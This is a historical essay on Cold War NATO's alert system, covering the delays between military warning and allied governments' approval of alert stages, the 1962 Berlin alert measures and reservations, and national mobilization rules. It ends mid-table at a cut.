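# NATO's alert system and the delay between military warning and allied decision

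## Who could warn and who could decide in Cold War NATO

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance that twelve North American and West European countries founded in April 1949. For its first forty years, its main task was to deter a Soviet attack on Western Europe and to resist one if deterrence failed. The Soviet Union and its East European allies formed an opposing alliance, the Warsaw Pact, in 1955. By the 1970s the Pact consisted of the Soviet Union, Poland, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria. Neither side kept its whole army ready to fight. Each would have needed days or weeks to call up reservists, move divisions and bring supplies forward, so each watched the other for signs of these preparations.

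In Cold War NATO, the people who could warn of an attack were mostly not the people who could order a response. National intelligence services and the alliance's military commander in Europe watched for preparations for war. The commander could then ask for a higher stage of alert, but most of the measures needed the approval of the allied governments, and any one government could delay it. How many days would have passed between the warning and the approval, and would enough have remained to prepare a defense? How far did the allies shorten the delay? The same questions now arise for AI, because international warnings about it also go to groups of governments that must agree before they can act together.

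### Ambassadors and capitals

Article 9 of the North Atlantic Treaty created the North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest political body, and gave every member a seat. At first the foreign ministers filled those seats, and according to NATO's history of its own military structure they met four times between September 1949 and May 1950. Because a crisis could arise between meetings, a 1952 conference in Lisbon put the Council into permanent session, with a Secretary General in the chair and an ambassador from each government, called the Permanent Representative. The Council could then meet at short notice, but reaching a decision took longer because a Permanent Representative speaks for a government and often has to ask it for instructions.

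NATO's members do not vote but consult until they reach a result all of them can accept. NATO (2023) describes this consensus as the sole basis of its decisions since 1949. Michel (2024), in a paper for the Swedish Defence Research Agency, points out that the treaty explicitly requires unanimity only for inviting new members, and that the rest is custom. According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), which does research for the US Congress, the Council has consensus when no government states an objection.

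A government can therefore dislike a decision and still let it pass. Greece did so in 1999, when NATO went to war over Kosovo. Polls showed that 95 percent of the Greek public opposed the intervention, yet the government chose not to object, and it sent no forces on the combat missions. Greece might well have refused if the rules had required its explicit approval.

Governments do most of their deciding before an item reaches the Council, in committees, in talks between delegations and in their capitals. When ambassadors still cannot give a national position at the table, the Secretary General or a committee chair can use the silence procedure, which means circulating a text with a deadline. The text stands unless a government objects in writing by then, in which case it normally goes back to a committee for more work. The Secretary General can try to persuade reluctant governments but cannot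 overrule them. Michel is describing recent practice, and details may have differed in, say, 1975, but ambassadors depended on instructions from home then too.

Governments had a reason to keep this power. In Article 5 they agreed to consider an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America an attack on them all, but left each member to choose what help to send. Michel recounts that the United States insisted on the loose wording to reassure a Congress that did not want to hand its power to declare war to an international body. Standing permission for a NATO general to mobilize national armies would have raised the same worry in every parliament.

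Allied consensus could still be quick. Within 24 hours of the attacks of September 11, 2001, the allies invoked Article 5 for the first time. But the attack had already happened, so nobody had to judge whether it was coming, and the decision did not commit any member to a particular action. On October 4, the Council agreed to eight specific measures of help that Washington had requested. Agreeing to mobilize before a war would have been much harder, because every government would have had to accept large, visible sacrifices based on evidence that might prove wrong.

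### The committee without France

One member's objection could block an allied decision for years. In 1963 NATO's military planners drafted a strategy that would have let the allies answer a Soviet attack in stages, instead of relying on massive nuclear retaliation as the existing strategy did. France rejected it, and work on the draft stopped that autumn. Several other governments were also uneasy, according to Pedlow's official history, *NATO Strategy Documents 1949-1969*, but France was the main opponent.

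In March 1966 France announced that it would leave NATO's integrated military structure, the system of joint headquarters and commanders. President Charles de Gaulle wrote to President Lyndon Johnson on March 7 that France meant to recover "the full exercise of its sovereignty" throughout its territory, according to CVCE's *Political consultations on defence matters after France's withdrawal*. France stayed in the alliance and kept its seat on the Council. The other members moved their headquarters from France to Belgium in 1967, and they shifted defense matters in which France took no part to the Defence Planning Committee, which had overseen force planning since 1963. Pedlow describes the committee as the Council meeting without France, "at Fourteen instead of at Fifteen". The fourteen approved the outline of the new strategy in May 1967.

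For decades, the allies could use the Defence Planning Committee to get around French objections. In February 2003, with a war in Iraq approaching, Turkey asked the Council to have plans drawn up for its defense, and France, Germany and Belgium objected. After several days, Germany and Belgium accepted a compromise that moved the request to the committee, which quickly agreed. France rejoined the military structure in 2009, and the allies dissolved the committee a year later.

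After the change, an alert in the 1970s still needed the approval of fourteen governments, one fewer than before. These included Iceland, which had no armed forces. NATO's planners also still had to consider France, whose troops and territory lay directly behind the front in West Germany. People, including American analysts who studied NATO's reaction time in 1975, kept calling the approving body "the Council".

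### What the commander commanded

The Supreme Allied Commander Europe, or SACEUR, would have asked for the alert. After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the allies feared a similar attack on divided Germany, and in September the Council decided to build an integrated force under one commander. General Dwight Eisenhower became the first SACEUR that December, and his headquarters, SHAPE, opened in April 1951. The foreign ministers wanted him to have enough authority in peacetime to organize and train the national units into a single force, and he would command those units in war.

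GAO's *Relationships Between U.S. And NATO Military Command Structures* (1977), a report to Congress by the American government's auditors, shows how little SACEUR commanded in peacetime. The United States commanded its own troops in Europe, except for certain air defense units and a few other forces it had designated to answer to NATO in an emergency. Operational command of the American combat forces promised to NATO passed to SACEUR at various stages of alert, a transfer that officers called "chop". Supply and other support units stayed under national command even in war, although SACEUR's divisions could not have fought for long without them.

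SACEUR was always an American, and he also headed the US European Command, so he already commanded the American troops in Europe through that national chain, under orders from Washington. He had no such second post over West German, British, Dutch or Belgian forces, so he depended on their governments for those troops.

GAO's auditors doubted that a command with almost no control over its forces in peacetime could credibly take charge of them in war. US plans provided for the United States to direct American and allied forces itself if NATO failed to function. The auditors thought a complete failure unlikely, but they accepted that the United States might have to take charge temporarily until the members approved military action, which implies that approval could come late.

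### Why a few days mattered

A late approval would have mattered less if the forces had been in place, but many were not. Allied armies kept many units below wartime strength and relied on reservists to fill them. Some units were based far from the part of the front they were to defend. The United States had about 310,000 military personnel in Europe in 1975, including four and two-thirds army divisions, but reinforcements from the United States would have had to cross the Atlantic. Some of these reinforcements had equipment stored in European depots, so the soldiers could fly over and collect it.

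Soviet staff officers estimated how fast NATO could build up its forces, and American intelligence obtained some of their estimates. According to the CIA's *Warsaw Pact Concepts and Capabilities for Going to War in Europe* (1978), one Soviet assessment held that NATO could, without an earlier alert, put its first main line of ground units in position within one and a half to two days and fly two divisions from the United States in three. Another held that NATO, with French help, could have more than 35 divisions or their equivalent in Central Europe after five days and some 50 after thirty. All these times are counted from when the order is given. The CIA considered such Soviet estimates cautious and sometimes exaggerated, so the real build-up would probably have been slower.

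Many Warsaw Pact units also needed reservists before they could fight. The CIA expected the preparations for a large attack to be massive and hard to hide, which gave NATO a chance of warning.

### From M-day to D-day

Military planners call the day a side begins to mobilize M-day and the day of the attack D-day. Four easily confused intervals fall between the Warsaw Pact's M-day and its D-day.

*Preparation time* is the number of days the attacker needs between deciding to prepare and attacking. If mobilization immediately follows the decision, preparation time runs from M-day to D-day. *Warning time* also ends on D-day but is shorter, because it begins only when a warning reaches the people who must decide. *Decision time* runs from when a warning or request reaches those people until they approve action. *Mobilization lag* is the number of days by which NATO's M-day would have followed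 the Pact's.

Brown, Kelly and colleagues (1975), in *The Timeliness of a NATO Response to an Impending Warsaw Pact Attack*, a study for the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, divided the mobilization lag into two parts. The SACEUR lag lasts until SACEUR recommends mobilization, and the Council lag lasts from then until the governments approve it. For a Pact build-up of 30 days, they estimated a SACEUR lag of about 7 days and a Council lag of about 8. The governments would be approving Reinforced Alert, the stage at which SACEUR would take operational command and units would begin to mobilize and deploy.

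A full timeline also needs the day of the first warning. The CIA was confident that it could tell American leaders within one day that the Warsaw Pact was moving to full readiness for war. The early signs of a slow build-up would have been harder to read, so day 1 is an optimistic assumption.

| Interval | Begins | Ends | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation time | Day 0: the Pact's M-day | Day 30: D-day | 30 |
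| Warning time | Day 1: the warning reaches governments | Day 30: D-day | 29 |
| Decision time | Day 7: SACEUR's request reaches the Council | Day 15: governments approve | 8 |
| Mobilization lag | Day 0: the Pact's M-day | Day 15: NATO's M-day | 15 |
| Time left to mobilize | Day 15: NATO's M-day | Day 30: D-day | 15 |

Of the 29 days of warning, 15 were left for mobilization because the decision came 14 days after the first warning. If NATO had needed 20 days to fill its units and bring the first heavy reinforcements across the ocean (a figure chosen only for the arithmetic), it would have been five days short, although the original warning allowed nine days more than it needed. The decision took 8 days counted from SACEUR's request, so a government that blames the Council for the whole 14-day delay is leaving out the six days the commander spent deciding whether to make the request.

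Brown and colleagues worked out only the 30-day case. With a preparation time of 15 days and the same lag, approval would have come on the day of the attack, but this estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a hurried build-up would have alarmed everyone sooner. Brown and colleagues also expected that during the lag SACEUR would use what authority he had and some governments would start preparing on their own.

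Better intelligence would not necessarily have brought approval sooner. The CIA considered a warning to be a judgment that the Pact was taking steps that would enable it to go to war, and that war had become more likely. The agency did not expect its first warning to establish whether, when or where the Pact would attack, and it noted that the Soviet government might take the same steps only to strengthen its position in a crisis. A cautious cabinet could receive this warning on day 1 and decide to wait for firmer evidence, such as Soviet divisions moving toward the border. If it did, a spy's report three days earlier would have added three days to the warning time, but approval would still have come on day 15.

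## The alert stages and who could order each one

The rules of NATO's alert system determined how much SACEUR could have done while he waited for the governments. He could order some steps on his own but had to request others, and which steps he could order varied by alert stage and by government.

During a crisis over Berlin, NATO produced a short account of these rules. West Berlin lay inside East Germany, and its American, British and French garrisons depended on roads, railways and air corridors that Soviet or East German forces could close. By 1962 the allies had plans to test a blockade and, if necessary, use force against it. The Standing Group, a committee of American, British and French officers that directed NATO's military planning, wanted the alliance's forces on alert before anyone carried out the larger plans. Its *Study on Alert Measures in Support of Berlin Contingency Plans*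 (1962), issued in revised form on October 28 as SGM-593-62, explained what this would require.

### Three systems and their rules

The alert system had three parts, which NATO could combine as a crisis required. The Formal Alert System was for a war that approached gradually. Its three stages, Simple Alert, Reinforced Alert and General Alert, each brought a list of political and military measures into force. The State of Military Vigilance was for tense periods that might pass without a war. It contained only military precautions, which troops could keep up for a fairly long time. The Counter-Surprise Military System was for an attack that came with little or no warning, leaving no time to work through the formal stages. Its two states, Orange and Scarlet, contained the measures that NATO's forces needed to survive and still carry out their missions.

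Three officers, the Major NATO Commanders, could declare alerts across their whole commands: SACEUR, the Supreme Allied Commander Atlantic and the Commander-in-Chief Channel.

| Stage | Purpose | Who declared it | Approval normally needed | Emergency exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of Military Vigilance | Military precautions for a tense period | The major commanders | None at the time, within powers that each government had delegated | None |
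| Simple Alert | First stage of a gradual move from peace to war | The major commanders | The governments, through their ambassadors to the Council | If delay might endanger their forces, the major commanders and their immediate subordinates could act alone, within delegated powers |
| Reinforced Alert | Second stage, with mobilization and deployment | The major commanders | The governments, through their ambassadors to the Council | If time was too short for the Council, the commanders consulted the Standing Group and needed only the governments concerned |
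| General Alert | Final stage | Not specified | A decision of the Council | Ambassadors could authorize it individually for their governments |
| State Orange | Protection against a surprise attack | The major commanders and their immediate subordinates, each in his own area | None at the time, within delegated powers | None |
| State Scarlet | The same, with perhaps only minutes left | The major commanders and their immediate subordinates, each in his own area | None at the time, within delegated powers | If the nations concerned had agreed beforehand, the major commanders could pass the power down to army group, tactical air force and comparable naval commanders |

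Commanders had the most freedom over purely military measures. They could declare Military Vigilance in a mild crisis, or State Scarlet with an attack minutes away, without a meeting of the Council. To match a slow Warsaw Pact build-up, which fell between these two cases, NATO would have had to call up reservists, use civilian transport and move troops, and commanders needed approval for those steps. The delay in the 1975 study therefore applies to gradual crises, where commanders had the least authority even though NATO had the most warning.

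### Powers that governments had lent in advance

Even the commanders' own powers extended only as far as each government had delegated them. If an attack had seemed a day away, SACEUR could have declared a Simple Alert without asking, but only for the forces of governments that had given him that authority beforehand. The declaration would not have applied to any other government's forces until its ministers approved it.

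Some governments would delegate only limited powers to SACEUR in advance. The Council discussed the Berlin study on November 21, 1962. The minutes, also titled *Study on Alert Measures in Support of Berlin Contingency Plans* (NATO, 1962), record that the Italian ambassador said Rome could not grant SACEUR wider powers in advance for constitutional and political reasons. At the same meeting West Germany, whose territory would have been the battlefield, agreed to give SACEUR operational command of its assigned forces at Simple Alert, or as soon as NATO put the counter-surprise system into effect, instead of at Reinforced Alert, as previously planned.

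Even in an emergency, a commander had no delegated power to order a Reinforced Alert. If the situation was too urgent for the Council, he could go directly to "the individual governments concerned" and, with their approval, put all or some of the stage's measures into effect. The Standing Group did not define which governments were concerned. Presumably it meant those whose troops or territory the measures involved, in which case SACEUR could have had American, British and West German units on Reinforced Alert while other governments were still discussing it. He would have saved the time of a Council meeting but would still have had to wait for ministers in each of the three countries.

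A General Alert, the final stage, required either a decision of the Council or the authority of Permanent Representatives "acting individually on behalf of their governments". The ambassadors could use this second route even if there was no emergency. Ten governments could apparently have authorized a General Alert while the other five were still hesitating. The alert would hardly have bound the five, since nobody had approved it for them. Their absence could have left gaps in the defense, because national corps stood side by side along the front in West Germany. The drafters may have had in mind a war in which the Council could no longer meet. Still, the wording matters for the argument that consensus would have paralyzed the alliance, because an objection could have stopped the Council from deciding but could not have stopped willing governments from acting without a joint decision.

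### What a stage contained

Commanders and governments put a stage into force by carrying out a list of coded measures. The first letter of SACEUR's codes gave the stage, S for Simple and R for Reinforced, and the second seems to have given the field, such as C for communications, L for logistics, M for mobilization and O for operations. The Standing Group listed the measures that SACEUR was likely to want in a Berlin crisis. The corrected edition of that list, from May 1963, has 20 measures from the Simple Alert and 16 from the Reinforced Alert, which is only part of each stage. Many were routine, such as more staff at headquarters, extra signal troops, a daily intelligence summary and work on airfields, but others would have been hard for any cabinet to approve in peacetime.

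SOH, a Simple Alert measure, meant moving atomic weapons from their storage sites to the units that would fire them. No ambassador explained an objection to SOH in the Council's debates on alerts in October and November 1962, so the likely reason for hesitation has to be inferred from their more general worries. The Dutch ambassador feared that applying every alert measure in a Berlin crisis might alarm the enemy unduly, and few measures would have alarmed Soviet commanders more than nuclear warheads leaving their depots. SOH also came before ROH, the Reinforced Alert measure that would give NATO commanders operational control of the American troops at the nuclear storage sites. The weapons would therefore have begun to move while their American guards were still under national control.

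RIF, a measure at the Reinforced stage, meant censoring private communications. The ambassadors did not debate it either. Canada had approved it so fully that SACEUR could order it without declaring any alert, perhaps because few Canadians outside the forces would have noticed. A government in the path of the attack, however, would have had to open its own citizens' letters while the country was still at peace, and then defend the decision in parliament.

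Under RMD, the mobilization measure, governments would bring certain earmarked units (those promised to NATO but still under national command) up to strength and assign them to SACEUR. The drawback was that reservists would leave their jobs and everyone would know. In Norway and the Netherlands the problem began a stage earlier, because their national plans tied a large call-up to the Simple Alert. The Norwegian ambassador spoke of grave political and economic consequences, and his Dutch colleague pointed out that a government could not quickly undo the requisitioning of private cars.

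ROB transferred operational command to SACEUR and his subordinate commanders. The Standing Group considered it vital because NATO's commanders had no authority to deploy forces until they had operational command. Another measure, ROD, covered the deployment of assigned and earmarked forces, but it was of little use to SACEUR without ROB. Governments could see that ROB would place their armies under a foreign general. Turkey withheld its approval until November 28, 1962, when its ambassador withdrew the reservation, according to that day's minutes (NATO, *Alert Measures in Support of Berlin Contingency Plans*, 1962).

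Ambassadors had two broader objections to the lists. The Canadian ambassador noted that civilian precautions, unlike military ones, need public announcements, which could themselves make a crisis worse. He added that NATO might not be able to sustain an alert it raised too early, and that having to stand forces down in the middle of a dispute over Berlin would make the West look less determined than before. In September, Dutch officers had warned, in comments that NATO (1962) circulated, that the Soviet Union could deliberately raise the tension again and again until the alliance had revealed its whole alert system.

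### Reservations

A government that did not want to approve a measure in advance entered a reservation. The stage could still come into force for the alliance, but in that country the reserved measure would have to wait until the government had reconsidered it during the crisis.

The number of reservations varied widely between governments. Belgium had 33 on Reinforced Alert measures in July 1962 and had cut them to 22 by October 11, when the Council held the debate recorded in NATO's *Alert measures* (1962). Denmark had about 20. The United States, which supplied SACEUR, still had 11 in late November, while Canada had five and Greece two.

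These totals are a poor guide to how ready a country was. The Dutch had recently lifted three of their five reservations after finding that the measures no longer applied to the Netherlands under NATO's new defense plans, so those three had never delayed anything. Britain had few reservations, and its ambassador believed that none affected measures vital to the Berlin plans. But he warned that some measures his government had agreed to, particularly those that brought units up to full strength, depended on a decision to mobilize, for which ministers would need Parliament's authority. He could not predict when in a crisis that decision would come.

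Canadian officials sorted alert measures into four categories. Commanders could carry out Category I measures whether or not anyone had declared the related alert stage, but Category II measures only after the declaration. Category III held the reserved measures, and Category IV those that did not apply to Canada. The Berlin plans required commanders to request selected Reinforced Alert measures while no more than a Simple Alert was in force, when those in Category II would be as unavailable as the reserved ones. The Canadian chiefs of staff noticed this and ordered a second look at the four Atlantic measures concerned. One of them was number 250, by which the Atlantic commander would assume operational command, his equivalent of ROB.

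The Standing Group argued that reservations caused four kinds of harm. The most basic was uncertainty, since a commander could not plan on a reserved measure without knowing whether or when he would get it. Questions and answers about each reservation would also crowd the communications network just as operations were beginning. General Guérin, who represented the Standing Group at the Council, said 1,222 messages would have to be sent and deciphered when the lines would be overloaded or partly destroyed, but he did not explain the figure. The six governments whose totals appear in the minutes together held about 60 reservations that autumn, so either each reservation required many messages or the other governments held far more.

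If several countries began the same measure on different days, large movements of troops and transport could also end in serious disorder. A Belgian column might, for instance, need railways that the Dutch or German government had not yet taken over. Finally, many measures, such as preparing demolition charges, bases and supply lines, took several days to have any effect, so a government that lifted its reservation at the last moment would approve a measure that could no longer help. The Standing Group wrote that such a delay "may well prove disastrous".

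The ambassadors disagreed about how serious the matter was. The Belgian called plans that depended on alert measures nobody had fully delegated "a false show of firmness", and argued that the alliance would have to move at "the pace of the slowest member government". His French colleague replied that governments which had not delegated their powers in peacetime might still do so when needed, and he suspected that the reservations owed more to national prestige than to constitutions. He thought that if everyone knew the allies would act at the critical moment, much of the problem was already solved. The Italian ambassador was sure that governments would drop their reservations in a real attack.

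Guérin accepted the point about the allies' will and said that the Standing Group had never questioned it. His objection was practical and is hard to answer, because 15 determined governments would still have had to exchange the messages, and the measures would still have taken days to work. The French argument is strongest for an open attack, when no cabinet would need persuading. It is weaker for a build-up whose purpose was unclear, when starting the slow measures early would have helped most. A slow government would have harmed the common defense without necessarily stopping the others, because a commander could alert part of his area and governments could act individually. The Belgian ambassador's comparison to a convoy moving at the speed of its slowest ship is therefore too simple.

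### One request through a Berlin crisis

The Standing Group divided a Berlin crisis into phases and assigned alert measures to each. A crisis could begin on the road from West Germany, where allied convoys pass through Soviet or East German checkpoints.

In phase IA there are only signs that the Soviets or East Germans are about to interfere with access. SACEUR warns his subordinate commanders and, if he thinks it necessary, declares a State of Military Vigilance under powers that governments have already delegated to him. Officials in the capitals and at the Council arrange to keep themselves informed.

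Phase IB begins when the interference is definite, for example when guards turn a convoy back. The United States, Britain and France decide what to do, after consulting the other allies if there is time. They may send a probe, a small force that tests whether the other side means to block the way. The probe is under three-power command and does not require NATO's forces to be at any formal state of alert. Once the three powers have decided to launch it, SACEUR can ask for authority to declare a Simple Alert in all or part of his area, or to take selected measures from it. The Atlantic and Channel commanders can declare Military Vigilance themselves and can also ask for selected measures.

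The governments had to approve these requests and then carry out the measures. In the Standing Group's planning table, "national authorities" authorize the alert, and the Council's task is to put its emergency procedures into effect. So the Council was where the governments' approvals came together, and it had no armed forces beyond those of its members.

Because of the order of events in phase IB, a probe could meet resistance while SACEUR's request was still on its way to the capitals. The Standing Group knew that such a test of strength could escalate very rapidly. It wrote in the same study that alerting action must begin before any Western response, and that the allies might even have to delay an operation until their forces were ready enough. It still allowed probes to start without a formal alert in force, as long as commanders had begun to take precautions. This compromise between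 speed and safety gave the three powers a way to act that did not depend on the other 12 governments.

In phase II, the Soviets clearly intend to keep the route closed. The allies increase the pressure without starting offensive combat, and negotiate intensively while their forces build up. The commanders now ask for authority to declare a Simple Alert and selected Reinforced Alert measures, which for SACEUR are the list of 16.

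In Canada's case, nine of the 16 measures in this request were already in Category I, including ROB and RIF, and six did not apply. Only RMD remained, so SACEUR would have had to wait for Ottawa to decide whether to mobilize two-thirds of a division and assign it to him. Canadian officials thought this wait would not harm the Berlin plans, because the troops' arrival depended on the time needed to gather ships and cross the Atlantic. They were probably right about a short confrontation over Berlin, since the troops would have come too late anyway. But if the confrontation had grown into a war, each day Ottawa spent deciding could have delayed their arrival by a day.

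If the route was still closed in phase III, political leaders were to choose a military operation from the catalogue of plans. Before NATO carried out its own plans (BERCON on land and in the air, MARCON at sea), its forces were to be on Reinforced Alert with selected General Alert measures added, although SACEUR expected to need none of those measures. The commanders had to request the alert again, and the governments had to approve both the alert and the operation itself. The American ambassador, reassuring governments that feared losing control, called this "a double guarantee" that the alert would match the military action. It also gave any hesitant government two decisions to delay instead of one.

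All these phases assume that governments stay ahead of events, and a revision made in October 1962 shows how carefully they guarded their control over alerts. The Standing Group approved the first version of its paper on October 23, the day after President John F. Kennedy announced the presence of Soviet missiles in Cuba. It acted then "due to the present international situation", according to a covering note, NATO's *Study of Alert Measures in support of Berlin Contingency planning* (1962). In the first version, NATO's *Study on Alert Measures in Support of Berlin Contingency Plans* (1962), SACEUR "might declare a Simple Alert" in phase IB, and might declare State Orange if the allies flew probes in the air corridors. In phase II the commanders "would declare" a Simple Alert. The revised version of October 28 has them "request authority" to declare it in both phases and drops State Orange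 from the Berlin sequence.

The revision also weakened a sentence about what governments accepted when they agreed to the Berlin plans. In the first draft, their agreement included "implicit agreement to the timely execution" of the alert measures. In the revision, five days later, it included only an understanding that the plans depended on those measures. The commanders did not lose any power, because the general rules for declaring each stage were the same in both versions. The first draft had described the phases as if the commanders would get approval whenever they wanted it.

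Several governments still found the phases too mechanical. The Norwegian ambassador argued that a probe the allies could call off at once should be accompanied by alert measures they could call off just as easily, and he wanted governments to choose the measures at the time. The Standing Group's representative assured the Council that there was "no question of automaticity". On November 28, a month after the revised paper appeared, the Council took note of the phases as a basis for further planning, subject to the agreement of Greece and Turkey, whose ambassadors were still waiting for instructions. Italy and Portugal accepted the accompanying requests for faster national procedures only because the requests were not binding. The month this took doesn't show how fast the allies would have moved in a crisis, but SACEUR entered 1963 with a detailed list of the measures he would need and no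 promise that governments would approve them.

### What changed after 1962

A June 1965 background paper, NATO's *Alert Stages/Measures in Support of Berlin Contingency Planning* (1965), repeats the phases almost unchanged, with the same 16 Reinforced Alert measures, and adds the level of alert that each type of operation required. For a small probe by road or rail, SACEUR's forces were to be somewhere between Military Vigilance and Simple Alert. Larger three-power ground operations, and air attacks on ground targets, required a Simple Alert plus the 16 measures. The BERCON plans required a full Reinforced Alert and many measures that planners had scheduled for after M-day, so NATO would have had to do part of its mobilizing for a general war before it could begin a limited operation for Berlin.

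SHAPE had already told the Standing Group in September 1964 that it was rewriting its alert document and changing the designations of the measures, so codes such as SOH and RMD may not have kept their 1962 meanings. The Standing Group and then the Council would have to approve the changes.

A larger review followed HILEX-3, a crisis exercise that NATO held in February 1969, six months after the Soviet Union and its allies had invaded Czechoslovakia. The exercise simulated a possible threat to two members that stopped short of fighting. Ambassadors took part for the first time in the HILEX series, and officials in ten capitals joined in, though France declined. In June the Defence Planning Committee agreed to a joint civilian and military group to identify parts of the alert system that needed changing, as NATO's *Report by the Secretary General of Progress* (1969) records. The allies also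 agreed to compile an Alliance Emergency Book so that every headquarters and capital would have the same documents on how to consult in a crisis.

In the first half of 1970, a working group open to all the participating governments was rewriting the alert system. According to NATO's *Report by the Secretary General on Progress* (1970), the group was to improve the system as far as possible and remove "any remaining ambiguities and anomalies", while respecting the legitimate needs of member nations and the military authorities. It was to report later that year. It is unclear how much the group changed, or how the rules developed from then until 1990. The basic arrangement did survive the review, since in the 1975 study of mobilization lag SACEUR still asks for a Reinforced Alert and the governments approve it.

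## What mobilization and reinforcement needed from each government

By approving a Reinforced Alert, the allied governments would have promised to bring their earmarked units up to strength. Even if they had all approved it on the same afternoon, each would still have needed authority under its own laws to call up reservists from their jobs and divert trains from normal traffic.

In *NATO's Interacting Models of National Mobilization*, Simons (1980) compared the mobilization plans of the seven countries that defended the central region under NATO command: Belgium, Britain, Canada, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany. He sorted the plans into a Continental model and an Anglo-American model, which differed mainly in how much a government could do before it formally mobilized.

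### Conscripts and early recalls

The Continental countries drafted young men for 6 to 15 months, mostly into the ground forces. The men then remained liable for recall, usually until age 49 or 50, though for ordinary soldiers in West Germany and the Netherlands this liability ended sooner. Most of the armies planned to fill their understrength units with individual reservists, while the Dutch recalled whole companies of men who had trained together. Large reserve formations with a core of regular soldiers would also have had to assemble, collect their equipment and then travel to their positions in West Germany.

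The Continental parliaments had already authorized their defense ministers to recall a set number of ground force reservists before formal mobilization. A minister could fill key posts early in a crisis, quietly and without disrupting the economy. In West Germany and the Netherlands, the first men recalled were still legally on active duty but on leave. Defense ministers could have used these powers while the Council was still discussing SACEUR's request, which could have shortened the effective delay.

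They covered only a small part of the reserves, however. Governments could call up most reservists, and use emergency powers over transport and civil services, only after formal mobilization. In Belgium and the Netherlands the full cabinet could order it, and parliament would debate its extent afterward. In West Germany the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, first had to declare a national emergency. West Germany therefore had the strictest requirement on the Continent, even though the fighting would take place there and all the other armies needed its roads and railways.

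### Volunteers and formal acts

Britain, Canada and the United States had no conscription by then and had not set aside ground force reservists for early recall. They planned to send regular troops first and to mobilize formally before calling up large numbers of reservists.

British law gave the Secretary of State for Defence more power than any other NATO defense minister had. Under the Reserve Forces Act of 1966 he could call up as many reservists as he wanted, in the Queen's name, when "national danger is imminent" or a great emergency has arisen. He had to inform Parliament at once, and it would be recalled if it was not sitting. Four years before the act, the British ambassador had warned the Council that ministers would need Parliament's authority to mobilize. Simons described the power as unencumbered "in theory, at least", and a minister who had to face Parliament immediately would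 have been unlikely to use it without the cabinet's backing. Britain planned to send some reserve battalions to Germany early, which neither Canada nor the United States intended to do.

A slow formal decision would have harmed Canada least. It would have brought its brigade group in Germany up to strength with regular soldiers from home, and its reservists would have joined the regular forces as individuals. The government would have decided on formal mobilization, and Parliament would quickly have taken on an advisory and supervisory role.

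*Public Law 94-286* (1976) allowed the U.S. President to order up to 50,000 members of the Selected Reserve to active duty at any one time, each for at most 90 days, without a declaration of war or national emergency. He had to report his reasons to Congress within 24 hours, and Congress could end the call-up by resolution. The limit covered all the armed services together. Simons pointed out that the Air Force might need reservists to fly troops to Europe, which would leave fewer places for the Army support units those troops would need on arrival.

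Beyond that limit, according to Simons, Congress had to declare or affirm a state of national emergency. Until then, the military also could not use the full Civil Reserve Air Fleet, the commercial airliners that airlines had promised for wartime. Simons concluded that most of the American reinforcements could not cross the Atlantic quickly without these aircraft.

Logistics Management Institute's *Evaluation Plan* (1978), written for a U.S. mobilization exercise, listed several levels of national crisis, each with its own set of presidential powers, and predicted that it would not always be clear which powers the President could use alone. Congress could be slow to pass new legislation if it doubted that the crisis was important. Delay in one measure could also hold up another. The President could extend the service of soldiers already in uniform on his own authority, but he might hesitate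 to do so before Congress approved a draft, because the burden would fall only on people who had volunteered.

The table lists these steps alongside each country's number of army reservists. The reservist numbers come from the Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Air and Ground Conventional Forces for NATO* (1978), an overview written for Congress.

| Country | Before formal mobilization | Formal step | Army reservists |
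|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Minister recalls a set number | Bundestag declares an emergency | 1.8 million, 540,000 of them available immediately |
| Netherlands | Minister recalls a set number | Full cabinet decides | 350,000, 40,000 of them available immediately |
| Belgium | Minister recalls a set number | Full cabinet decides | 620,000, 120,000 of them in ready units |
| Britain | Regular troops move; Secretary of State may call up reservists if danger is imminent | Government acts and Parliament oversees | About 353,000 |
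| Canada | Regular troops move | Government acts and Parliament advises | 19,000 organized for short notice |
| United States | Regular troops move; President calls up at most 50,000 reservists | Congress declares or affirms an emergency | 739,000, including the Air Force |

The 50,000 reservists the President could call up on his own authority were about one in fifteen of the American reservists in the table. That was enough for a useful first wave, but not for the support a long war would need.

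### How fast American divisions could arrive

The United States had the equivalent of five divisions in West Germany and stored full sets of weapons and vehicles in European depots for two more. Weeks and Maroni (1978) estimated in *U.S. Air and Ground Conventional Forces for NATO*, a companion paper on transport and supplies, that a division with stored equipment needed about one day to fly over and one day to collect it. An armored division that had to bring everything by air would have taken somewhat more than 14 days.

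About eight American divisions were expected to be in Europe 21 days after mobilization began: the five already there, the two with stored equipment and one armored division brought by air. The first ships would arrive after two or three weeks. Ships could have delivered the equivalent of four divisions within 30 days, but only with improvements at the American end that Congress had not funded.

Under the 1975 estimate, NATO would have had 15 days to mobilize, and seven American divisions could have been ready in that time. The eighth would have been arriving as the fighting began, and the first ships might have been just reaching port. If NATO had mobilized on the same day as the Pact, 30 days before the attack, all eight divisions would have been in Europe for nine days when the attack came, and ships would have been unloading for at least as long.

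Stored equipment could make up for part of a slow decision. Weeks and Maroni calculated that with three more sets of equipment stored in Europe, about ten American divisions could be there within 10 days. In the same example, the divisions would have been in place on day 25, even though the governments had used 15 of the 30 days. The Defense Department planned to store the extra sets by 1983.

Storing equipment in Europe had drawbacks. Troops in the United States could not train with it, and the Warsaw Pact could attack the depots. Because the Army was already short of some items, filling the new depots might have meant buying another $0.7 billion to $3 billion of equipment over five years or taking it from the reserves. The stored equipment did not speed up the political decision, and it helped only if soldiers could reach it and then get to the front.

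### Landing in a country still at peace

Reinforcements depended on the host country to reach the front. Apart from airlift, the European allies were responsible for almost all military transport within Europe. Weeks and Maroni judged that these allies had more than enough trucks and trains to support every NATO force, although some American observers doubted that civilian workers would be reliable in wartime.

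Before mobilization, the problem was control over this transport. Simons wrote that if the United States flew over large numbers of regular troops before the European governments had mobilized, commercial traffic would still be occupying the docks and air terminals, and trucking firms would be serving their ordinary customers. The reservists assigned to unload military cargo would be at their civilian jobs. Even if Washington decided early, its troops could therefore arrive in a country that was not yet able to receive them.

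An example shows how the two decisions interact. It uses Weeks and Maroni's estimate that an American division is equipped two days after the American M-day. It also assumes, for illustration only, that West Germany needs three days after its own M-day to clear terminals and call up handling units, and that the trip to the front then takes two days.

| Case | American M-day | West German M-day | Division equipped | Transport ready | Division at the front |
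|---|---|---|---|---|---|
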